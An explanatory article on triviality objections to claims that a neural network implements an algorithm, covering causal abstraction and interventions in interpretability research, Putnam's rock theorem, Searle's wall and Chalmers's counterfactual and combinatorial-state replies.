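# Triviality objections to claims that a neural network implements an algorithm

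## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Triviality objections apply to claims that a system, such as a brain or a neural network, carries out a particular algorithm. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts on examples. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network gets from input to output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps from the network's internals, and they often conclude that a network implements some algorithm that a person could follow. Their evidence is usually a decoding map, a function from the network's internal states to the values of the algorithm's variables. The objection is that such maps are too easy to find. If any map counts, almost every system implements almost every computation, and we learn nothing about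 a network from the claim that it implements a particular algorithm.

### Functions and algorithms

A function fixes one output for each input. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and many algorithms can compute the same function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a function and an algorithm as a hypothesis about how something solves the task. The vision scientist David Marr built this distinction into his levels of analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies to AI. His computational level concerns the problem a system solves, and his algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes it uses to solve it. His third level, the implementation level, concerns the physical parts that carry out those processes. In the debate over triviality, "implementation"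 instead means the relation between a system and an algorithm when the system carries out that algorithm, and not merely one with the same outputs.

A small task illustrates the difference. Its input is four items in order, and the correct answer is yes if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The answer is therefore yes for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but no for A, B, C, C. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call this task hierarchical equality and train networks on it. Psychologists had used it for decades to test whether animals and infants can recognise a relation between relations; humans and chimpanzees succeed, but pigeons so far have not.

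The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 records whether the first pair matches (1 for same, 0 for different), B2 records the same for the second pair, and a last step sets the answer C to 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. With items A1 to A4 that can only be 0 or 1, the whole computation fits in sixteen rows:

| A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
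| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
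| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The function maps the four A columns to C. Columns B1 and B2 belong to the algorithm, and one can fill in C without them. For example, a procedure can count the 1s in the A columns and answer yes if the count is even. It always gives the right answer, but it never checks whether two items match. Someone who sees only the inputs and the answers cannot tell which procedure produced them.

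Other rival algorithms work for items of any kind. Geiger and Wu's group considered one that records only whether the first pair matches and another that records only what the first item is. Both leave the rest of the computation to the final step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that checks the first pair, works out the final answer from all four items in a single step, and copies that answer to the output. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches.

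Trained networks may also differ from one another in this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, wrapping round to 0 after 58 as on a clock face with 59 hours. In both designs that they compared in detail, the networks came to place the numbers around circles. One design used ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) weighs the parts of its input against each other. That network appeared to add the two numbers' angles, which involves multiplying the inputs together. The other design held attention constant. Its network appeared to average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and to find the pair of opposite slices containing that average. They named the first algorithm Clock and the second Pizza.

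Clock and Pizza both give the right sum, but the scores that a network assigns to its answers should follow a different pattern under each. Two points on nearly opposite sides of the circle have an average close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart, so the score of the correct answer should fall as the inputs move apart under Pizza but not under Clock. Zhong et al. reduced the constant-attention network's input representation to a single circle and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75%.

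Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reject the conclusion that there are two algorithms, although the evidence for it looks good. They identified all the neurons that take part in a given representation, studied each group as one geometric object, and compared hundreds of circuits statistically. They conclude that networks of both designs implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations. Researchers therefore disagree about whether there is one algorithm or two even for one-layer networks that add two numbers, where every weight can be inspected. The answer may depend on whether they look at neurons singly or together.

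### Layers, hidden states and maps

The simplest neural networks consist of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list, which becomes the input of the next layer. Each number in the new list is the activation of one neuron. The hidden state at a layer is the whole list it produces for a given input, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

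A layer usually combines two operations. The first makes each new number a weighted sum of the old ones, plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this operation is linear, so it can rotate, stretch or flatten a space but cannot bend a straight line. The second operation is non-linear. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a non-linear operation, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of linear maps is equivalent to a single one.

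The pairs task needs the non-linear step from the start, because no weighted sum with a cut-off can separate "same" from "different". The sums for 0,0 and 1,1 add up to the same total as the sums for 0,1 and 1,0, because each item is 0 once and 1 once in each group. The sums in one group therefore cannot both lie above the cut-off while those in the other both lie below it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard construct a network by hand that solves the task on binary items. Its first layer has four neurons:

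- h1 = max(0, A1 − A2)
- h2 = max(0, A2 − A1)
- h3 = max(0, A3 − A4)
- h4 = max(0, A4 − A3)

For the input 1, 0, 1, 1 the hidden state is (1, 0, 0, 0). The neurons h1 and h2 are equal exactly when the first two items match, and h3 and h4 are equal exactly when the last two do. Later layers combine the four values into a single output, which should be zero when the pairs are alike and positive when they are not. A decoding map for this network sets B1 to 1 if h1 equals h2, and B2 to 1 if h3 equals h4. After this layer, a weighted sum is enough to tell whether a pair matches, since h1 + h2 is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for any other.

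Training rarely produces a network that stores each item in its own neuron. In another toy network, from the paper by Geiger and Wu's group, the weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so the input (0, 1) becomes the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and each neuron's value depends on both items. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees recovers the first item as the first coordinate and the second item as the second. Decoding maps for trained networks therefore often begin with a rotation or some other change of coordinates, so it matters which changes of coordinates researchers permit.

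### Causal models and interventions

Researchers compare a network with an algorithm by describing both as causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. The pairs algorithm is a causal model with seven variables, and a network is one with a variable for every neuron. Anyone who has the weights already has a complete causal account of the network at that level. Researchers want an algorithm to give a shorter account, in terms that people understand, that is still true of the network.

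An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally sets it, and lets the rest of the computation run. For the items 0, 0, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and the answer is 0. Fixing B2 at 1 changes the answer to 1, although the items stay the same. The hand-built network allows a corresponding intervention. Its hidden state on these items is (0, 0, 0, 1), and setting h4 to 0 makes the output zero, which means "alike". Researchers often copy the new value from a run on another input instead of choosing it by hand, which is called an interchange intervention. Here the value could come from a run on 0, 0, 1, 1.

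Interventions can distinguish between algorithms that inputs and outputs alone cannot. The counting procedure has no variable for whether the second pair matches, so it yields no prediction about the effect of changing that variable alone. Neuroscientists can seldom test a brain this way, but researchers can measure and change every activation in an artificial network exactly. Causal abstraction is the formal theory that uses such tests to define implementation.

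### The simple mapping account

The simplest account of implementation makes no mention of interventions. Hilary Putnam proposed it in the 1960s, and later philosophers named it the simple mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* formulates it, a physical system performs a computation just in case two conditions hold:

1. There is a mapping from the physical states of the system to the states of the computation.
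2. The physical transitions mirror the computational ones: whenever the computation goes from state s1 to state s2, a system in a physical state that maps onto s1 goes into a physical state that maps onto s2.

Physical systems generally have far more states than algorithms do, so in practice the mapping assigns many physical states to one computational state. In the hand-built network, every hidden state in which h1 and h2 differ maps to B1 = 0, whatever the exact activations. Under the decoding map given above, each of the sixteen inputs produces a hidden state that decodes to the correct B1 and B2, and then an output that decodes to the correct C. The network therefore implements the two-variable algorithm on the simple mapping account.

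The account does rule out a map that recovers the number of 1s in the input from this layer, because the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both produce the hidden state (0, 0, 0, 0). But the two conditions allow gerrymandered maps, which group states that may have nothing in common except that grouping them makes the computation give the right result.

### What the claim is for

Researchers want to know which algorithm a network implements so that they can predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Of the two procedures for binary items, checking each pair should still give the right answer when the items are shapes and arrows instead of 0s and 1s, as long as the system can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. Counting 1s would fail because there are none to count. Geiger, Harding and Icard make the same point about a child who has solved the task with shapes and faces. If the child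 has learned the two-variable algorithm, the child should also succeed with arrows, and failure would be a reason to withdraw the claim that the child had learned it.

There is some experimental support for this use. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing a language model's internal variables helps predict when its answers are correct. In one of the five tasks, the model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds, and the unfamiliar inputs include prices with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. The strongest method takes the internal value the model computes on a new input and inserts it into runs on familiar inputs that the model gets right. If those runs then produce the model's answer to the new input, the method counts that answer as probably correct. The average score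 for ranking correct answers above wrong ones rose by 13.84% over earlier methods. However, the study started from algorithms that earlier work had already checked, and it located the variables with linear maps only. The result is evidence for implementation claims made under those restrictions, but it leaves open whether a claim based on an arbitrary map would predict anything.

The triviality worry is that, without restrictions on the map, a claim of implementation is almost never false. Putnam and later John Searle argued this about ordinary physical objects such as rocks and walls, and Sutter and colleagues have proved a version for neural networks. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, for any network and any algorithm, some map aligns the two. Arguments and proofs of this kind are called triviality results. If they apply to the claims that interpretability researchers make, then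 "this network checks each pair and compares the results" adds nothing to "this network gives the right answers", and looking inside the network has added no support for the prediction about arrows.

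## Putnam's and Searle's arguments that implementation is trivial

Triviality arguments began in the philosophy of mind, where one influential theory, functionalism, relies on the idea of implementation. Functionalism is the view that a mental state, such as pain, is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. The role consists of the inputs that cause the state, its effects on the system's other states, and the outputs it leads to. In the computational version, these are the roles of states in an abstract machine, and anything that implements the right machine has a mind. If an object that plainly has no mind turns out to implement that machine, the theory wrongly implies that the object has one.

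Ian Hinckfuss gave the example of a pail of water in a discussion at the Australasian Association of Philosophy in 1978. Water standing in the sun contains a huge amount of small-scale activity, down to the collisions of its molecules, and some of that activity might match the functional organisation of a human being. William Lycan, who published the example in 1981, took the point to be that the water might by chance have a human's organisation for a while. On that reading, functionalism has to accept only that a mind might occasionally arise this way. Hilary Putnam later argued, without relying on chance, that such a match exists between any ordinary object and any machine of a certain kind, over any period.

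### Putnam's theorem

Putnam published his proof in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, quotes the theorem: "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". "Realization" is Putnam's word for implementation. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock or a chair. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. The automata in the main proof have no inputs or outputs, so each state has exactly one successor, and the starting state determines the whole sequence.

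Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof in detail. It needs three premises:

1. An ordinary open system is never in the same total state twice. A total state is the complete physical condition of the system at an instant.
2. Any collection of total states counts as a state of the system, however little its members have in common. Logicians call such a collection a disjunction: the system is in the state if it is in this total state, or that one, or that one.
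3. A system implements an automaton over a period if its actual states in that period map onto the automaton's states in the right order, and each brings about the next.

Putnam argues that an ordinary system never returns to exactly the same state, because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks always reaches it and changes it slightly. Chalmers accepts this for the sake of argument. He notes that signals from several sources might cancel out and let a system return to an earlier state, but that a theorem about every system that never repeats a state would still be strong.

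Putnam's example is an automaton with two states, A and B, and two rules: from A go to B, and from B go to A. Started in A, it runs A B A B A B A. The physical system can be a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam let s1 be the collection of all the total states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. He defined s2 in the same way for the next minute, and so on up to s7. The map then looks like this:

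| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Group | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | a | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | b | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | a | A |
| 12:03 | s4 | b | B |
| 12:04 | s5 | a | A |
| 12:05 | s6 | b | B |
| 12:06 | s7 | a | A |

The rock is in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6. It therefore goes through the states a b a b a b a, which map onto the automaton's run.

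The premise that the rock's total state never repeats keeps this map consistent. If the total state at 12:00:30 came back at 12:01:30, it would belong to both s1 and s2, and the map would have to send it to both A and B. Since no total state returns, the seven collections never overlap, and one can group them in any way. For an automaton that cycles through three states, C, D and E, one groups s1, s4 and s7 as C, s2 and s5 as D, and s3 and s6 as E. Under this grouping, the rock runs through C D E C D E C during the same seven minutes. The method works for any automaton without inputs. One works out the automaton's sequence of states, matches each state in the sequence to a minute, and groups the minutes that have the same state.

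Chalmers thinks some critics misread Putnam when they complained that his states change with time. The clock times only pick out which total states belong to a group. Whether the rock is in state a depends on its physical condition alone, so if it somehow returned to a condition from s3 at midnight, it would be in state a again. A better complaint is that the groups are gerrymandered, since s1, s3, s5 and s7 have nothing in common except that they give the right sequence. The simple mapping account has no rule against this. *Computation in Context* (2024) formulates the account so that the system's microscopic states are first grouped into types, and Putnam's construction depends entirely on that grouping.

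### What the theorem proves

Putnam wanted more than a coincidence between two sequences, so he also argued that being in state a causes the rock to pass into state b. Suppose all that a mathematically omniscient being knows about the rock at 12:02:30 is that it is in state a and what forces act on its surface. Putnam used a principle of physical continuity to argue that those forces fit just one of the total states grouped into a, so the being could identify the exact total state. It could then use the laws of nature and the later forces on the rock to calculate that the rock passes into state b.

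Chalmers objects to using the outside forces that act on the rock after it is in state a. Those forces are most of what determines the rock's state over the next minute. A claim that state a causes the next state has to hold without relying on them, and state a does not determine the next state if a small change in the weather would have led to a different one.

Even without the causal step, the theorem shows that for any system that does not repeat its total state, any stretch of time and any automaton without inputs, the system's actual states can be grouped so that they follow the automaton's sequence. This result concerns a single run, so it does not cover what the rock would have done on a warmer day or the parts of the automaton's table that the run leaves out. If Putnam's automaton also had the rules "from C go to D" and "from D go to E", no state of the rock during those seven minutes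 would correspond to C, and the proof would give no reason to expect that any state of the rock leads to one that corresponds to D. In Chalmers's terms, Putnam matched a trace of the automaton, the list of states it visits on one occasion. Every system that implements the automaton produces this trace when it starts in A, but a system can also produce it without implementing the automaton.

The map is also useless for prediction. At 12:08 the rock is in a total state it has never been in before, which the map does not cover. One can extend the map only by looking up what the automaton does next and adding the new state to the group that fits. Someone who understands the automaton perfectly and has the complete map for the first seven minutes can therefore predict nothing about the rock's eighth minute. The internal variables that Huang and colleagues used to predict when a language model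 would be right could not have come from such a map.

### The version with inputs and outputs

Putnam did not claim that a rock implements computations with inputs and outputs, which include most interesting ones. A system has to be able to receive inputs and produce outputs of roughly the right kind, and he accepted that one cannot assign these to physical events as freely as internal states. He argued for the more limited result that any physical system implements every automaton that gives the same outputs as it does for the same inputs.

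Automata with the same input-output behavior can differ greatly inside. Chalmers gives the example of two automata that output zero for every number they receive, one of which first calculates exhaustively whether the number is prime. Under Putnam's result, a device that does nothing but output zero would also be testing for primes.

The same thing happens with the pairs task. Suppose a machine counts the 1s in the items 0, 0, 0, 1 and answers no, as the pairs algorithm does. Putnam's method labels whatever total state the machine is in after the second item "first pair same", and whatever total state it is in after the fourth "first pair same, second pair different". By this labeling, the machine has checked both pairs on this run, although nothing in it compares one item with another.

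The result again holds for only one run. The labels were right for the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1, but the construction doesn't guarantee that the machine's states would match the algorithm on other inputs. Guaranteeing that requires an addition to the machine, such as a component that records every input, and Chalmers shows that this fix works for simple automata of this kind.

### Searle's wall

John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990), his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, and he returned to the argument in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He began with Alan Turing's definition of computation, on which a machine writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape according to a program. A home computer contains no literal 0s or 1s, only voltages that engineers treat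 as 0s and 1s. Other writers had pointed out that water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats and mice with some cheese could be used just as well.

Searle argued that computers differ from things like carburettors. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. The textbook definition of a computer requires only that someone can assign 0s and 1s to an object's states, and one can do that to anything. Searle concluded that on this definition every object is a digital computer under some description, and that for any program there is some sufficiently complex object that implements it. He claimed that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would implement every program,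 including any that the brain implements.

Searle offered this as an assertion with an example, not as a proof. He did not define the structure of WordStar, construct a map or choose a period of time. He requires the wall to be big enough, whereas Putnam's theorem has no size condition because its construction uses only the passage of time. Putnam's results also do not cover this case because WordStar takes keystrokes as inputs and puts text on a screen, while the wall does neither. Chalmers replies that even ignoring the inputs and outputs, the wall's molecules almost certainly lack the causal organisation that the program requires.

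Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, and he mentioned proposals that would require causal relations among the program's states, or the possibility of programming and controlling the machine. His main claim, which did not depend on the result, was that syntax, the property of being a symbol such as a 0 or a 1, is not a physical property like mass. A system's state is computational only relative to someone who interprets it that way. He wrote, "Computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." He compared computers to chairs. An explorer might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but nothing functions as a chair unless someone uses it or regards it as one.

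Searle conceded that scientists could discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a run of vi, the text editor on his own computer. He denied only that finding the pattern would amount to finding a computation. A researcher who claims that a neural network implements the pairs algorithm may mean only that such a pattern exists and that the network's answers depend on it. If so, Searle's point about observers is mostly a dispute over the word "computation". The serious threat to the claim comes from his wall example, which suggests that patterns might be so easy to find that finding one tells us nothing. Chalmers accepts a mild form of observer-relativity. Most systems implement several computations, and an observer can choose which to talk about, but whether the system implements the chosen one does not depend on the observer.

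Searle also denied that a program explains anything about a system that nobody programmed. In his view, knowing that a pattern exists tells us that something causes it and lets us predict later stages from earlier ones, but it does not tell us how the system works. His word processor simulated a typewriter very well, but nobody concluded that typewriters work by running word-processing software. Prediction also requires the pattern to continue, so we cannot predict from a pattern that somebody selected afterwards to fit what the molecules had already done.

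### What Putnam and Searle wanted to refute

Putnam's target was computational functionalism, a view he had done much to establish. If a rock implements every automaton without inputs, and implementing the right one is enough for having a mind, then rocks have minds. The version with inputs and outputs leads to behaviourism, the doctrine that having a mind is only behaving in certain ways. If every system with the right behaviour implements the right automaton, then requiring the automaton adds nothing to requiring the behaviour. This was a serious charge because functionalists had presented their theory as an improvement on behaviourism. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, summarises the arguments similarly: a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or amounts to a description of behaviour.

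Searle argued against a different thesis, which he called Cognitivism: that the brain is a digital computer. He distinguished this from the thesis that the mind is a program, which he believed his Chinese Room argument had already refuted. In that argument, a person follows a program's rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. He accepted that a computer can simulate the brain, since computers can simulate the weather too. He wanted to know whether the brain is a computer in the way that the heart is a pump. If the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas are all digital computers, then learning that the brain is one doesn't explain how it works.

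Fresco (2014), in *The triviality "account" examined*, objects that arguments of this sort refute the claim that cognition is computation only by implying that there is no fact of the matter about what digital computation is, which leaves computer science without a subject. A defender of functionalism can likewise treat Putnam's theorem as evidence that his definition of implementation was wrong. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, describes this as the traditional defence of the computational theory of mind. Because the triviality claims rely on the simple mapping account of implementation, the theory's defenders add conditions to that account.

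Putnam could use his theorem to reject a theory of mind without solving the problem it raised. Interpretability researchers who want to know which algorithm a network uses have no such theory to give up. They need either a definition of implementation that excludes the gerrymandered maps or a reason why those maps don't undermine their claims.

### How strong the results are

The claim that implementation is trivial can mean several things, depending on how many systems it covers, how many computations each system is said to implement, and how much of each computation the system has to match.

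| Argument | Systems | Computations | What matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinckfuss's pail, as Lycan read it | A pail of water | A human's functional organisation | Some interval, by chance |
| Putnam's theorem | Every ordinary open system | Every finite automaton without inputs | One actual run |
| Putnam's version with inputs and outputs | Every system with the right behaviour | Every finite automaton with that behaviour | One actual run |
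| Searle's wall | Any sufficiently complex object | Any program | A pattern that Searle did not specify |

Searle's claim about the wall is the broadest and has the least support. Weaker claims may be easier to defend. *Dancing with pixies* returns to Putnam's argument after Chalmers's criticism and tries to establish a weaker claim than the original. Chalmers points out that every system implements a one-state computation and that most implement a two-state one. These results are harmless, because a definition of implementation becomes empty only if it makes complex computations just as easy to implement.

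*Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* separates two ways a theory of computation can fail. It may not determine which systems compute at all, or it may not distinguish one computation from another. Rocks and walls illustrate the first failure, but nobody doubts that a neural network computes something. Putnam's version with inputs and outputs covers far fewer systems than his theorem about rocks, but it is the damaging result for networks. Researchers look inside a network to choose among the algorithms that fit its behaviour, and this version implies that the network implements all of them at once. The 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues concerns the same choice.

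### Where the later constraints apply

Few critics of Putnam's argument have disputed his premise that open systems are never in the same state twice. Most have challenged his other premises or assumptions he did not state.

Anyone who restricts the map to natural, simple or linear groupings rejects the premise that any collection of total states counts as a state. Chalmers does not do this because he sees no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he thinks the line has to be objective if it decides which things have minds. That reason has less force for a researcher who wants a useful explanation of a network, not to settle whether it has a mind.

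Chalmers instead denies that matching the actual sequence of states is enough. He also requires that the system would have made the right transitions in circumstances that did not arise. Causal abstraction is a reply of the same kind.

The states in Putnam's automata also have no parts, because A and B are just labels, whereas the pairs algorithm has separate variables for the two pairs. Chalmers's definition of implementation requires separate parts of the system for separate parts of the computation, but the philosopher Mark Sprevak argues that it still doesn't block the triviality arguments.

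Putnam and the simple mapping account both assume that implementation requires only a map. Some philosophers deny this, holding that a computation must also have a function or that its states must represent something. Searle agreed that a pattern is not enough, but he thought the missing requirement was an observer, which a more demanding map would not supply.

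## Requiring causal structure: counterfactuals, inputs and separate parts

Putnam's map covers only what the rock did between 12:00 and 12:07. An obvious reply is to require that the map also cover states the rock could have been in, inputs it could have received, and parts that could have varied separately. Chalmers considers these requirements in that order, and after each one he looks for a trivial system that still passes. He is nearly satisfied only when such a system would have to be larger than the known universe.

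### States the system could have been in

Under Chalmers's rewritten definition of implementation for automata without inputs, some map must take the system's physical states onto all the automaton's states. For every rule "from P go to Q" in the automaton's table, being in a state that maps to P must cause the system to enter a state that maps to Q.

The rule has to hold however the system came to be in the first state, and even if the actual run never uses it. The ordinary "if" of logic is too weak for this, because it makes a conditional true whenever its condition never occurs. The rock never enters a state that maps to C, so "if the rock is in C, it passes into D" would automatically be true. Chalmers therefore requires what he calls strong conditionals, which also specify what would happen in situations that did not arise.

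Putnam had already replied to a similar demand, that the rock would not have passed into state b if it had not been in state a. On the philosopher David Lewis's analysis, whether that is true depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and Putnam thought that similarity between worlds was vaguer than the notion he was trying to explain. Chalmers's conditionals require that a system in state a goes on to state b in all situations, or perhaps most, including situations very unlike the actual one. This requirement does not depend on ranking worlds by similarity. He compares it to gravity, which would not be a law if masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

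The rock as Putnam described it fails this test, but a rock with a clock and a dial passes. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part with many possible settings that stays wherever it is set. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain both. In a rock, radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on the rock can serve as the dial.

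A system needs only a clock to implement Putnam's automaton, which alternates between states A and B. If odd readings are mapped to A and even readings to B, a system in A will always pass into B, because an odd reading is followed by an even one under any conditions.

The dial is for states that the run leaves out. Take another automaton with two states, whose rules are "from A go to B" and "from B stay in B", and start it in B. It runs B B B B and never visits A. Write [2, 1] for the state in which the clock reads 2 and the dial is at 1. The construction then goes like this:

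1. The dial is at 1 during the actual run. The state [1, 1] maps to B, where the automaton starts, and the later readings follow the rules, so they map to B as well.
2. The automaton's state A has not come up, so [1, 2] maps to A. The rules lead from A to B, so the later readings at this setting map to B.
3. If the automaton had more states, the dial's third setting would cover the next one left out, and so on until none remained.

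| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | B | B |
| 3 | B | B |
| 4 | B | B |

If someone had turned the dial to 2 before the start, the system would have begun in A and passed into B, as the table of rules requires. A last clock reading would have no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of readings. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, even if implementation requires the strong conditionals to hold.

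Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing a mind, instead of tightening the conditionals. From each starting state, such an automaton follows a single sequence of states that ends in a loop, and a clock with a dial already has that much structure. A wind-up toy, or a videotape of someone's life, could go through the same sequence of states as the person, but the person could also have done something else if the world had gone differently.

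### Inputs and the machine that remembers everything

An automaton with inputs can branch, because its present state and input together determine its next state and output. The strong conditionals must now hold for every combination of state and input.

If the same map from physical states to machine states must be right for every possible input, a clock fails the test. For example, a machine might read 0s and 1s and have two states, Even and Odd, which record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A 1 changes its state and a 0 leaves it alone. If the clock's first reading maps to Even, its second reading must map to Even when the input is 0 and to Odd when the input is 1. The clock shows the same second reading in both cases, so no map can be right for both.

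The clock's trouble is that different inputs lead it into the same state. Chalmers's repair is an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A list of the inputs so far will do. Each list then maps to whatever state the automaton would have reached after reading it:

| List of inputs | State of the automaton |
|---|---|
| (none) | Even |
| 0 | Even |
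| 1 | Odd |
| 0, 0 | Even |
| 0, 1 | Odd |
| 1, 0 | Odd |
| 1, 1 | Even |

Adding a 0 or a 1 to any list produces a list with the right label, so all the conditionals hold. A dial again covers the states that no list reaches. Therefore, any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

The same list would also work for the pairs algorithm if the algorithm is described as an automaton that reads one item at a time. After four items, the lists 0, 0, 0, 1; 0, 0, 1, 0; 1, 1, 0, 1; and 1, 1, 1, 0 all map to "first pair same, second pair different". A machine that only counts 1s therefore implements the pairs algorithm once it has a recorder, although the recorder has no effect on its answers. Likewise, Chalmers accepts that a device that always outputs zero implements the prime-testing automaton once it has a recorder and a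 dial, though he calls this result counterintuitive.

Far fewer systems now count as implementing a given automaton than when a clock and a dial were enough, because a rock, for example, does not have the right outputs. But Putnam's charge that functionalism reduces to behaviourism still mostly holds, because two people who behave alike would implement the same automata as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

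Chalmers gives another argument for this conclusion, one that needs no recorder. Any two finite automata that give the same outputs for the same inputs implement a common simpler automaton, by a theorem of automata theory. For example, the prime tester that always outputs zero and the device that just outputs zero both implement a machine with one state. Suppose any structure beyond the simple automaton needed to produce a system's behaviour is irrelevant detail. Then two systems that behave alike have the same mind, whatever goes on inside them. To avoid this, a functionalist must give up either that assumption or automata of this kind.

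One might object that the recorder does not count because it never affects the output. Chalmers is unsure that requiring causal relevance would work, since some automata do complicated calculations but always output zero. The requirement might wrongly imply that an automaton of this kind does not test for primes when it does. He leaves the option open and changes the kind of automaton instead.

### Separate parts

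Chalmers's replacement is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components, each with its own set of possible values. The rules determine each component's new value from the input and the old values of some or all of the components. To implement one, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the strong conditionals must hold for every combination of values.

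The effect is visible with two components, X and Y, that can each be 0 or 1. At each step, X becomes 1 if X and Y were equal and 0 if they were not, while Y keeps its value:

| X, Y now | X, Y next |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A clock and a dial would be enough to implement the automaton if the four rows were four states without parts. They are not enough when X and Y have their own regions, each with its own clock and dial. Suppose the first region is in a state that maps to X = 0. Its clock moves to the next reading regardless of what the second region is doing. That reading has to map to X = 1 if Y is 0 and to X = 0 if Y is 1, and no map allows both. The first region can follow the automaton's rules only if its next state depends on the second region, so the system needs the interaction between parts that the automaton describes.

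Giving each region its own list of inputs fails for the same reason, because each list grows independently of the other. A fake works only if every region records the complete previous state of every region. With two regions the records double in length at each step, and with three they triple. After a hundred steps with three regions, each record is about 5 × 10^47 times its original length, and Chalmers points out that the system would then be larger than the known universe. For an automaton as complex as a brain, this would happen within a fraction of a second.

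He still thinks such a giant, if it could exist, should not count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism beneath each transition, or some condition of causal relevance, but leaves the details to others.

The argument from size helps only with long computations. The pairs algorithm takes two or three steps, too few for a fake to grow large. A network could hold a copy of all four items in each of two groups of neurons, and a researcher could label one group B1, for the first pair, and the other B2, for the second. Ruling out this labelling depends on requiring the parts to vary independently. Suppose a researcher puts the first group into its state for 0, 0, 1, 1, where B1 is 1, and the second into its state for 0, 1, 0, 1, where B2 is 0. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer no. A network that simply works out the answer from one of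 the copies will still answer yes, because that is the answer for both original inputs.

### Why each component needs its own place

Without the rule about regions, the whole improvement is lost. Suppose a clock with a dial implements the four rows of the table, W1 to W4, as states without parts. We can say that X is 0 when the clock is in a state that maps to W1 or W2, and 1 when the state maps to W3 or W4. Similarly, Y is 0 for W1 or W3 and 1 for W2 or W4. Every conditional then holds, so the clock counts as having two variables, although it has no interacting parts. Chalmers argues more generally that if an arbitrary map from states of the whole system can define each component, a combinatorial automaton is no harder to implement than the corresponding automaton without parts.

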